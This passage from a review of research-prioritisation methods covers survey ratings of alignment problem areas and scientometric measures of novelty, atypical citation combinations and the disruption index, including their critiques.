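|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
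| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Most of the top-ranked problems are in evaluations and monitoring, and most of the bottom-ranked ones are in the theory of deep learning. ELK and debate, the two problems in the theorists' story, ranked close together. Respondents rated ELK slightly more important and slightly less tractable than debate, which fits the story, but the gaps are 0.15 and 0.25 of a point, with ten or fewer raters each.

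The exact ranks mean little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have fallen to third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. Raters also disagreed widely about some areas. Twelve people rated the tractability of "verifiable and robust AI architectures", a relative of the provably safe designs on AE Studio's list. Their average was 3.33 on a five-point scale, but the variance was 2.97, which means that many answers were near opposite ends and the raters were split between enthusiasts and sceptics. The 16 people who rated work on detecting hidden abilities largely agreed, with an average of 4.25 and a variance of 0.20.

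Agreement among specialists doesn't show that they are right. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas they knew, so many of them were probably rating their own work, and because the survey was anonymous nobody can check how much this mattered. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. The list also did not include emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. The closest entries, on model organisms and on how fine-tuning changes a model, ranked 22nd and 28th. Tests of how well AI can do AI research received too few ratings to be ranked.

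Putting these ratings into the formula for neglectedness could also count neglect twice, because $T$ in the formula is the progress from a proportional increase in effort, while the survey asked about a fixed sum. Suppose $10 million pays for 25 researchers for two years. An area of 5 people would grow to 30, and an area of 150 would grow to 175. With equal $T$, the small area would gain nearly twelve times as much, since $\ln(30/5)=1.79$ and $\ln(175/150)=0.15$. A respondent who thought about the size of each area would already have included this difference in the rating, and multiplying by a neglectedness score would count it again.

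The two-year period in the tractability statement ends in early 2027. Someone could then compare the ratings with what each area achieved, at least for areas that received something like the extra money. Until then, the ratings are opinions, and the NIH results are a reason to use them more to rule out poor options than to rank good ones.

### Forecasting from published work

The literature itself can also be used for forecasting, because scientists tend to stay close to what they already know. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (2009) compared the real history of research on interactions between yeast proteins with 1,000 simulated histories in which the discoveries came in random order. By 1995, the network of known interactions included 390 genes, against about 655 in the simulations. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022)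 found similar habits among biomedical scientists. They connect only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and they do so faster when the facts are already close in the citation network. The remaining connections may be neglected for lack of money or interest, or because many combinations lead nowhere.

Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, modelled how scientists choose which chemical relationships to study in biomedicine, then simulated thousands of alternative strategies. The cautious strategy scientists actually followed suited the early exploration of a field and gave them steady careers. In a mature field, other strategies were much more efficient, and taking more risks and publishing failures would both have sped up discovery.

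If scientists are this predictable, a model of their habits should forecast what they will find next. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) builds such a model from a network of papers, materials, properties and researchers. A simulated walker starts at a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. The walker then moves to a material or author in that paper, picks another paper featuring that material or author, and repeats. Steps through authors imitate conversations between colleagues. Software then learns which materials tend to appear on the same walks as the property, and the 50 materials closest to the property are the forecast.

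This method used papers from before 2001 to forecast later discoveries about three energy-related properties, with, on average, twice the precision of a model trained on the text of abstracts. In a test on COVID-19, 38% of its top-ranked drugs entered clinical trials within a year, against 10% for the text model. Drugs enter trials because scientists think they are worth trying, so the COVID-19 result measures how well the method predicts researchers' choices, not whether the drugs worked. Sourati and Evans say that their models succeed by predicting scientists' predictions.

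Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, reran the method on the energy-materials and COVID-19 tasks and found that its accuracy depends heavily on how many walks the software samples. More sampling helps at first but can then make the forecasts worse, and the best amount is usually unknown until the discoveries have been made. They propose comparing the materials nearest to the property with those nearest to known examples of it, and stopping once the two lists have largely converged. On average, this came within 1.86 percentage points of the best setting in hindsight when the aim was to recover a broad list of discoveries.

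People who want neglected directions may find it more interesting to look instead for promising ideas that no group of scientists is likely to reach. In the classic example, Don Swanson noticed that one literature linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to the thickness of the blood, and another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. He inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, and experiments later supported him. Sourati and Evans search systematically for such gaps, which are pairs of ideas that seem scientifically related but have few researchers connecting them.

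### Scoring coherence and availability, step by step

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, adapted this idea to research on large language models, which overlaps with alignment. Random walks work badly there because machine-learning researchers publish so widely that a walk can get from nearly any idea to any other in two steps. They instead score each set of ideas on coherence, which is how well the ideas fit together, and availability, which is how likely existing researchers are to think of that set.

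1. A language model breaks the methods in 16,068 papers into short statements, each giving a technique and its purpose. Software groups the statements that express the same idea, which leaves 273 reusable "idea atoms". A typical paper contains about three.
2. A neural network learns to predict each atom in a paper from the atoms listed before it. For a set $S$ of $n$ atoms, coherence is the average log probability that the network gives them:
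$$C(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$
3. Two more networks learn which atoms tend to belong to the same researcher. They see part of an author's atoms and have to match it with the rest. The method then compares a new set $S$ with 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest ones as its availability, $A(S)$. Using the median prevents one author with very wide interests from making an odd combination look available.
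4. After putting the two scores on a common scale, written $z$, the method ranks every possible set of three atoms by
$$F_\beta(S)=(1-\beta)\,z_C(S)-\beta\,z_A(S).$$
A higher $\beta$ pushes the search further from what existing researchers would do.
5. A language model writes up the highest-ranked sets as short research proposals.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and looked for the combinations that appeared in 2025, which made up 2,424 of about 1.14 million possible sets. With coherence alone ($\beta=0$), the top 10,000 sets included 762 of these combinations, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Most of the 762 combined atoms that had already appeared together. Only 29 were strictly new, against 12 by chance. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 increased the number of strictly new combinations to 40 but reduced the total to 453.

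That is real foresight, though modest for new ideas, at 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. It also fades as the search moves toward less available ideas. At $\beta=0.6$ the list found 31 combinations, 16 of them new, which is not far above chance, and at $\beta=0.9$ it found none. The method generates its proposals at $\beta=0.7$. Artiles and colleagues rightly point out that less available ideas may take more than a year to appear. A deeper problem is that counting what people publish next can't properly test a method for finding what they won't publish.

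The quality ratings don't settle it either. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the method's proposals an average of 4.03, the same average as proposals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a little above the 3.75 for random sets of atoms. Claude wrote up the proposals for all the methods, so the ratings may partly reflect a language model's ability to make any three ideas sound sensible. Two members of the team also co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

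Neither score measures tractability. A coherent set resembles published papers, which is some evidence that people can do the work, but Artiles and colleagues check feasibility only when a proposal fails in an experiment. They suggest adding a check on computing needs, data and known proofs of difficulty. Availability is based on publications, so it doesn't distinguish overlooked combinations from abandoned ones.

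### AI tools and the choice of topics

AI may also be changing which problems scientists choose. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. This is a correlation, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. The paper also summarises a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI publish more, receive more citations and lead projects earlier, while scientists collectively study a narrower range of topics.

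These findings are compatible. Scientists can each bring an AI technique into their own field, where it is new, and still all end up on problems that suit the technique. If so, AI tools make some problems more tractable and draw people to them, which leaves other problems more neglected. A newcomer who finds one of these neglected problems should ask whether AI tools have only made other problems more attractive or also work badly on this one.

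Projects that AI agents carry out can also drift toward popular topics. Artiles and colleagues put 40 proposals through an automated system that refined each one, ran small experiments and wrote a report. Two of Claude's ten proposals were about interpretability, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. The count rose from four to five for Google's Gemini and stayed at zero for the availability method. Anyone who uses AI agents to explore a neglected direction should check that the report still answers the original question.

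## Unusual combinations of earlier work

Artiles and colleagues treat a research idea as a new combination of existing pieces. This view goes back at least to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described innovation in the 1930s as the carrying out of new combinations. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, give the example of the computer mouse, whose inventors joined electronics to a trackball. If most new ideas arise this way, researchers can test the third premise, that unusual combinations yield more breakthroughs than familiar ones, by measuring how unusual each paper's combination is and counting the breakthroughs.

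Many studies use a paper's reference list as a stand-in for the ideas it combines, because nobody can list the ideas in millions of papers by hand. They treat each journal as a body of related knowledge, so a paper that cites a machine-learning journal and a neuroscience journal counts as combining knowledge from both. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, atypicality, and applied it to 17.9 million papers from all fields.

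### From a reference list to a score

Uzzi et al. compared how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list with how often the pair would appear together by chance. Raw counts would be misleading, since two very large journals often appear together simply because so many papers cite each of them.

1. They listed every pair of references in each paper and replaced each reference with the journal it appeared in.
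2. They counted how often each pair of journals occurred in all the papers published that year.
3. A program shuffled the citation links at random. Every paper kept its number of references and its number of citations, with the same spread over time, but its subject no longer influenced what it cited.
4. They counted the pairs again in the shuffled networks, which gave an average (the expected count) and a standard deviation for each pair.
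5. They gave each pair a score:

$$z=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose 20 reference pairs in one year link a machine-learning journal to a neuroscience journal. If the shuffled networks contain 50 such pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 10, then $z=(20-50)/10=-3$. The pair is rarer than expected by chance, so it counts as unusual. Real scores can be much further from zero. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

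Uzzi et al. summarised each paper's scores with two numbers. The median measures conventionality, because it reflects most of the paper's sources. The 10th percentile measures novelty. If it is below zero, roughly a tenth or more of the paper's pairs are rarer than expected by chance.

Two references from another field can be enough to push the 10th percentile below zero. An interpretability paper with 28 references from machine learning and two from neuroscience has 435 pairs of references, 56 of which (13%) join the two fields. If pairs within a field score above zero and pairs across the two fields score below it, the 10th percentile is negative and the median is positive. If only one of the 30 references came from neuroscience, 29 pairs (7%) would join the fields and the paper wouldn't count as novel. If 13 did, more than half of the pairs would join the fields, and the median would be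 negative too.

Most papers combine earlier work in familiar ways. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and fewer than 3% had a median below zero. About 41% had a 10th percentile below zero. Citing across disciplines doesn't guarantee an unusual pair, since only 40% of journal pairs that crossed a disciplinary boundary scored below zero.

The score is still widely used, partly because the public database SciSciNet supplies it ready-made, but later researchers interpret it differently. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) counts a paper as novel if its 10th percentile is below zero. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) uses "atypical" only for papers that are also highly conventional, a much narrower group.

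### Hit rates for four kinds of paper

Uzzi et al. sorted papers published from 1990 to 2000 into four groups, based on whether a paper's median was in the upper or lower half and whether its 10th percentile was below zero. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in the whole data set after eight years.

| | Some unusual pairs (10th percentile below zero) | Few or no unusual pairs |
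|---|---|---|
| **More conventional half** | 9.11 hits per 100 papers | 5.82 |
| **Less conventional half** | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers drew mainly on very familiar combinations and added a few unusual ones. Papers that included unusual combinations but were otherwise less conventional did only slightly better than the average of 5 per 100.

Uzzi et al. emphasise mixing unusual and conventional combinations, but in their figures the two advantages simply add. Papers with unusual pairs have about 3.3 more hits per 100, whether the rest of the paper is more conventional (9.11 against 5.82) or less (5.33 against 2.05). Papers that are otherwise more conventional have about 3.8 more hits per 100, with or without unusual pairs. On these numbers, a researcher who gave up a conventional base to get some unusual pairs would have slightly fewer hits.

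When Uzzi et al. sorted papers more finely by conventionality, hit rates were highest between the 85th and 95th percentiles and fell above that range. Papers with unusual pairs had higher hit rates than papers without them at every level of conventionality.

Conventional sources may help partly because readers find new ideas hard to absorb. Uzzi et al. point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in the *Principia* using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in working them out. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. If authors often present new ideas through familiar ones, a reference list partly records how they explained an idea, which may differ from how they arrived at it.

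Teams were more likely than single authors to include unusual pairs. Of the papers with three or more authors, 49.7% had a 10th percentile below zero, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers, and the teams' papers were no less conventional overall. For teams, this fits the fourth premise, that people or teams who cross fields can capture the gain. A colleague from neuroscience can supply the two outside references and the reason for citing them, so nobody else has to retrain. But larger teams also had more hits than smaller ones when the mixture of sources was the same, so the way they combine ideas can't explain their whole advantage.

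### How much of the gap comes from differences between fields

A weakness of this analysis is that, for their main result, Uzzi et al. defined hits using one citation cut-off for the whole data set and did not adjust for field. Fields that receive many citations therefore produce more hits, and if papers in those fields also tend to have unusual pairs, the effect of field will look like an effect of unusual pairs.

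A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a database holds 1,000 biomedical papers, 8% of which are hits, and 1,000 mathematics papers, 1% of which are hits. Half of the biomedical papers and a tenth of the mathematics papers contain unusual pairs, but within each field these papers are no more likely to be hits than the rest. The unusual papers would then include 41 hits in 600, or 6.8%, and the others 49 in 1,400, or 3.5%. Pooling the two fields would therefore make unusual papers look about twice as likely to be hits.

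Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans replicated the study in 2014 and found that the differences shrank when they compared papers within fields. Uzzi et al. had already repeated their analysis in each of 243 fields and run versions that adjusted for field, and they reported that the same pattern held. Both findings can be right, because the pattern can hold within fields even if the differences are smaller there. "Nearly twice the hit rate" is therefore safer to treat as an upper estimate than as the gain a researcher in any one field should expect.

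### Pairs that nobody had made before

A pair can be rarer than chance and still have occurred hundreds of times. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test, counting only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. To measure this, they looked at which other journals each one tends to appear with, and calculated how similar the two patterns are. If $\cos_{ij}$ is the similarity between journals $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, a paper's score is

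$$\text{Novelty}=\sum_{\text{new pairs}}(1-\cos_{ij}).$$

One example is a 2001 paper by Peter Klein and colleagues on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. Klein's team connected what psychiatrists and neurologists knew about it with research on an enzyme that holds back gene activity, and showed that the drug blocks the enzyme. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of these were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Its score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty, even though earlier papers had already cited about 99% of its journal pairs together.

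Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 papers from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. Only 11% of the papers made a new pair, and over half of those made just one. Wang and colleagues called papers with scores in the top 1% of their field "highly novel" and other papers with at least one new pair "moderately novel". The table compares both groups with papers that made no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and reference list length.

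| Outcome | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations | +13% | +57% |
| Odds of being in the top 10%, rather than the middle 80% | +6% | +18% |
| Odds of being in the bottom 10%, rather than the middle 80% | −5% | +15% |
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations from the paper's own field | −10% | no clear difference |
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields | +37% | +95% |
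| Impact factor of the journal (roughly, its recent citations per paper) | −10% | −17% |

Highly novel papers were more likely to do very well and also more likely to do very badly. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, but the absolute difference is small. If about 1% of ordinary papers reach the top 1%, about 1.6% of comparable highly novel papers do.

Highly novel papers were riskier but also received about 16% more citations on average in these data. Some other measures of novelty give the opposite result. Wang and colleagues cite Lee Fleming's study of patents, which found that unfamiliar combinations of technologies received fewer citations on average, with more variation. They also cite a study of biomedical papers in which unusual combinations of subject terms went with fewer citations.

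Highly novel papers took time to gather citations. When Wang and colleagues counted only the first one or two years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the top 1% most cited. From the fourth year on they were more likely to be, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake ordinary papers. Highly novel papers in top journals also started slowly, so publication in lower-ranked journals doesn't fully explain the delay.

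Part of the reason is that most of the advantage came from citations in other fields, which arrive later. Within their own field, highly novel papers were less likely to be in the top 1% for the first seven years and no more likely afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialists resist approaches that don't fit the way they already work. A simpler possibility is that a paper that draws on two fields is only partly about either one, and some of its readers work in the other.

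The delay matters for judging alignment research, since most of today's agendas are less than four years old. Comparing their citations now would cover only the period when highly novel papers do worst or have only just caught up. Funders who wait for a better comparison may wait too long, especially if advanced AI arrives soon.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. They did this to leave out accidental pairings, but the rule also leaves out attempts that nobody followed up, which could have made new pairs look better than they are. However, they report similar results without the rule.

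### Whether the scores agree with experts

Both scores assume that the journals in a paper's reference list show how new its ideas are. One way to check this is to ask experts which papers contain something new and see whether those papers score higher.

*Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compares two scores with expert tags on 23,206 biomedical papers. The tags come from F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend papers and label them with terms such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The two scores are the first-time-pair score and a version of the atypicality score that is easier to compute. The table shows how the number of tags changes when a score rises by one standard deviation.

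| Tag | Expected direction | Atypicality | First-time pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel drug target | up | +59% | −4% |
| Technical advance | up | +29% | 0% |
| Interesting hypothesis | up | +18% | +2% |
| New finding | up | +7% | −4% |
| Confirmation of earlier work | down | −13% | −1% |
| Negative or null result | down | −20% | −5% |

Atypicality was related to every tag in the expected direction. The first-time-pair score mostly wasn't, and Bornmann and colleagues advise against using it to measure novelty. Even for atypicality, the models explained less than 3% of the variation in any tag, so the score can show a tendency across thousands of papers but is close to useless for judging a single paper. The "new finding" tag is also a weak test, because experts gave it to 70% of the papers.

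Atypicality did less well in a newer test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, used papers from *PLoS ONE* and tags from the same service, now called H1 Connect. They matched each paper that had a novelty tag with a paper without one from the same issue and discipline, with the same number of authors. Papers tagged for a new drug target had clearly more unusual sources than their matches, and papers tagged for a hypothesis had somewhat more unusual ones. For technical advances the difference could easily be due to chance, and papers tagged "new finding" had, if anything, more conventional sources.

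Bornmann and colleagues compared recommended papers with each other, while Zhao and colleagues compared such papers mainly with ones that no expert had recommended. An untagged paper may be as new as a tagged one if no expert on the service happened to write about it, so the matched comparison probably understates how well any score works.

Zhao and colleagues proposed their own score, based on how far apart a paper's medical subject terms are, and it agreed with the tags better. The differences were small, though, with tagged papers averaging 0.138 and their matches 0.135. They also repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, which counts each of the 874 tagged papers five times and makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

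### Novelty or distance between fields

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) argue in *New and atypical combinations* that atypicality mostly measures interdisciplinarity, which may be why it agrees only loosely with experts. They calculated atypicality for physics papers, using detailed subject codes instead of journals, and found a correlation of 0.91 with disparity, a standard measure of how far apart the fields in a reference list are.

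Novelty and interdisciplinarity are different, because some new ideas clearly don't join distant fields. Fontana and colleagues use an analogy from chemistry. Butane and isobutane both contain four carbon and ten hydrogen atoms, but the atoms join up differently and the two substances behave differently. Similarly, two papers can cite the same literatures but combine them in very different ways, and a score based on reference lists would be the same for both.

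When Fontana and colleagues shuffled references at random, so that they were unrelated to a paper's content, the distribution of the first-time-pair score hardly changed. The score also predicted citations about as well as before, which suggests that its link with citations comes from features such as the length of reference lists and the number of papers in each field, not from new ideas. Their test covered physics papers from one year and used subject codes, which behave differently from journals, so the result may not apply to all of Wang and colleagues' data. It still weakens the case for reading the 57% figure as a reward for novelty.

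Fontana and colleagues also looked at 61 papers that physicists regard as groundbreaking, some of which led to Nobel Prizes. These papers had an average atypicality of 0.62, the same as all the other papers. Sixteen were in the top 20% for their year, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and none was in the top 1%. The papers that reported giant magnetoresistance were not highly novel by either score. That discovery, which came from work inside one area of physics, earned the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics and made much smaller hard disks possible.

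Among these 61 papers, a small sample, atypical sources did not help identify which papers would matter. Nobel committees reward important discoveries, which needn't be unusual combinations, but a researcher who wants to make an important discovery has the same aim.

Many papers are new in ways that have little to do with their sources. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* used a language model to sort 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles by what their introductions claim as new. About 61% claimed only new results, and 37% claimed new theory, methods and results together. Articles that claimed only new results had 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than those that claimed all three. The discovery of emergent misalignment seems to count as a new result, since it came from noticing an unexpected effect of an ordinary procedure.

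Researchers don't always get their ideas from the work they cite. Bornmann and colleagues describe earlier interviews with researchers who wrote landmark papers in scientometrics. The interviewees said their ideas had come from practical problems and conversations with colleagues and people in other disciplines. They used the references mainly to place the idea in the field. Zhao and Zhang conclude in their review that, apart from peer review, there is no generally accepted way to measure novelty that works across disciplines.

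### What a researcher may infer from "unusual"

In these studies, a paper is unusual if its reference list combines journals or subjects that seldom appear together. Such a list is decent evidence that the authors drew on distant literatures, but weak evidence that they had a new idea. It doesn't show that the paper changed the direction of its field. The disruption index is meant to measure something closer to this, by checking whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, found that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science, although the disruption can take ten years or more to show.

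For someone choosing an alignment project, the most useful finding is that the unusual part of a hit paper is usually small. The results favour projects like the interpretability paper with two neuroscience references over projects that draw equally on both fields. AE Studio's idea of building prosocial AI from findings in neuroscience could take either form. A team could test whether one well-understood mechanism, such as the overlap between how the brain represents itself and others, suggests a training method, and judge the result by the usual standards of machine learning. Or it could try to build a new architecture and a new theory of social cognition together. Papers that mix their sources so evenly had a hit rate close to average, though this doesn't show that the larger project would fail.

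In the example, adding the two references would change the paper's score even if they appeared only in a closing paragraph about related work and the paper didn't contain the idea that connects them. Uzzi et al. observed how authors behaved when nobody was scoring them, so the pattern might not last if funders began to reward it.

The main results also compare published papers by different authors, so they leave out abandoned projects and can't show how the same researcher would have done with a more ordinary project.

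The scores would also work badly on alignment papers. Much of the field's literature is preprints and web posts, which belong to no journal. Large machine-learning conferences publish work on nearly every area of machine learning, so a paper that joined two distant areas could cite a single conference for both, and its score would show no combination. Fontana and colleagues make the same complaint about general journals such as *Science*. Anyone who wants to know whether a proposed combination is unusual in alignment would do better to search for the two ideas together and ask a few people in each area whether they have seen it tried.

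## Disruption: extending a dominant idea or replacing it

Most studies of unusual combinations judge papers by their citations, but two papers with the same number of citations can affect a field in opposite ways. One may apply the dominant idea to new problems, so that people cite it together with the work that introduced the idea. The other may replace that idea with a better one, so that people stop citing the older work. Whether unusual combinations yield more breakthroughs (the third premise) depends partly on which kind of paper counts as a breakthrough.

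The disruption index is supposed to distinguish work that extends a dominant idea from work that replaces it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019.

### How the index works

To score a paper, you sort the later papers into three groups and count them:

- $a$ papers cite the paper but none of its references.
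- $b$ papers cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- $c$ papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score is then

$$D=\frac{a-b}{a+b+c}.$$

If $a=60$, $b=20$ and $c=20$, then $D=40/100=0.4$. The score would be 1 if every later paper were in group $a$, and −1 if every one were in group $b$.

The size of the score depends heavily on $c$. Suppose the paper's reference list also included a famous work that 50,000 later papers cite without citing the paper. Even if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, $c$ would rise to 50,020 and the score would drop to $40/50{,}100$, or 0.0008. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, separate the two effects by rewriting the formula as

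$$D=\frac{a-b}{a+b}\times\frac{1}{1+c/(a+b)}.$$

The left-hand part shows whether people who cite the paper also cite its sources, and the right-hand part shows how well known the paper is compared with those sources. In the first example, they are 0.5 and 0.8.

In a sample of 1,000 papers, Lin and colleagues found that the most-cited reference received about 40% of the citations to a typical reference list. They conclude that the index mainly measures whether a paper has displaced that reference. This rarely happens. Among papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, so most scores are very close to zero.

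An important paper can have a negative score. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. A 1995 paper reporting the creation of a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted decades earlier, scores −0.58, though the work won a Nobel Prize. Both papers made an older idea more important, so people kept citing that idea.

### Recombining ideas and replacing them

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, argue that research on novelty has treated ideas as things to combine, when ideas also compete to do the same job. They give the example of a combined microwave and television, which would be new but wouldn't replace either appliance. Replacing an idea means doing the same job better, which they think usually takes close work on the same topic. Their main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Its seven references were works any young logician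 would have cited, but Turing used them to give logic a new foundation, based on what a machine could do.

They tested this first on a 2019 survey, in which 20 scientists from nine disciplines named 190 papers that had either extended earlier work or departed sharply from it. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21 and the others −0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper would score higher than a randomly chosen paper of the other kind about 83% of the time. The table shows five of the ten papers most often named as disruptive. Li and colleagues reverse the sign of the atypicality score, so a positive number here means a paper has some unusual pairs of sources.

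| Paper | Its most-cited reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick's double helix (1953) | Pauling and Corey's triple helix | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Turing on computable numbers (1936) | Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks (1998) | Milgram's small-world experiment | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| The Transformer, the design behind today's language models (2017) | Long short-term memory, an earlier design | 0.46 | not scored |
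| Simulated annealing, an optimisation method (1983) | The Metropolis algorithm | 0.29 | 17.36 |

Li and colleagues conclude that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than novelty does, but the survey had asked for papers that departed from earlier work, which favours the disruption index. They also scored nine papers that the editors of *Nature* had chosen for the journal's 150th anniversary. Across both lists, 17 different landmark papers have an atypicality score, and eight of them (47%) contain some unusual pairs, close to the 41% that Uzzi et al. found among ordinary papers.

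Stronger evidence comes from 41 million journal articles published from 1965 to 2024, in which papers with more unusual sources had lower disruption scores on average. This held in each broad area of research, in each period, for teams of different sizes and for papers with few or many citations. It contradicts the 2022 finding by Lin, Evans and Wu that atypical papers were more disruptive. Lin and Wu, who worked on both studies, now say that the earlier one did not clearly separate a paper's novelty from its conventionality. Citing the 2022 result in favour of unusual combinations without mentioning this would be misleading.

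Scientists who like unusual sources might also tend to write less disruptive papers. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed it about two and a half years later. When the later version had more unusual sources, its disruption score tended to be lower. When atypicality rose by 10 points, disruption fell by about 0.009. This is a substantial drop, since a disruption score of 0.02 is enough to put a paper in the top 5%.

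This comparison controls for differences between authors but not for the length of the reference list. One of the conference papers had 11 references and its journal version had 47. Later papers are more likely to cite something on a longer list, which moves them from group $a$ to group $b$ and lowers the score, however ordinary the added references are. Li and colleagues also measured novelty as the greatest distance between any two fields in the reference list, but adding references can never reduce that distance. A better test would use pairs whose reference lists changed in content but not in length.

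Li and colleagues then asked whether disruptive papers address the same topic as the idea they displace. They took 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations and used a language model to compare each paper's title and abstract with those of its most-cited reference. Papers with more unusual sources resembled that reference less, but among papers with positive disruption scores, the more disruptive ones resembled it more. After adjusting for field, decade, team size and other differences, the most disruptive papers ranked about 29 percentile points higher for similarity than the least disruptive.

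Lin and colleagues found that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 52% of the time, against 1.4% if fields were picked at random from a list of 292. Nobody chooses references that way, so the useful comparison would be with ordinary papers, which also mostly cite their own field.

### Local search and unconnected sources

Kaplan and Vakili (2015) found something similar when they analysed the text of nanotechnology patents. Patents that started a new topic tended to come from inventors who searched close to what they already knew, while broader combinations of knowledge were associated with economic value. An inventor who wants a useful product might therefore do well to search widely.

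Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, studied 53.8 million papers and measured whether the works in each reference list cite one another. A paper's "knowledge independence" is the share of its references that cite no other work on the list minus the share that do. If 12 of a paper's 30 references cite another work on the list, its score is $(18-12)/30=0.2$. Papers with higher scores were more disruptive, but they received fewer citations and took longer to get them.

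Yu and colleagues take this as a case for recombining separate bodies of knowledge, whereas Li and colleagues argue for close work on one topic. Both findings can be true, because atypicality depends on journals and independence depends on individual papers. A researcher can read only the two main journals of one field and still connect papers whose authors never cited each other. On this reading, overlooked connections help, and they can lie within a single field.

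Yu and colleagues also matched papers with similar recorded characteristics. They call this a randomised controlled trial, but nobody assigned reference lists at random. Part of the link may also come from how the index works. If a paper's references all come from one tightly connected literature, later authors in that literature will tend to cite several of them together, which raises $b$.

### Critics of the index and their opponents

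The best-known use of the index is a 2023 paper in *Nature*, in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the decline for papers to database entries with no recorded references. For such an entry, $b$ and $c$ are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from one of the original charts. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers listed without references against another database and found that 93 did have references. These gaps are more common in older records, so improved record-keeping could make science look less disruptive over time.

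Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains in the critics' own data when papers without references are excluded. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the entries they could check in the critics' sample weren't research. The sample included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

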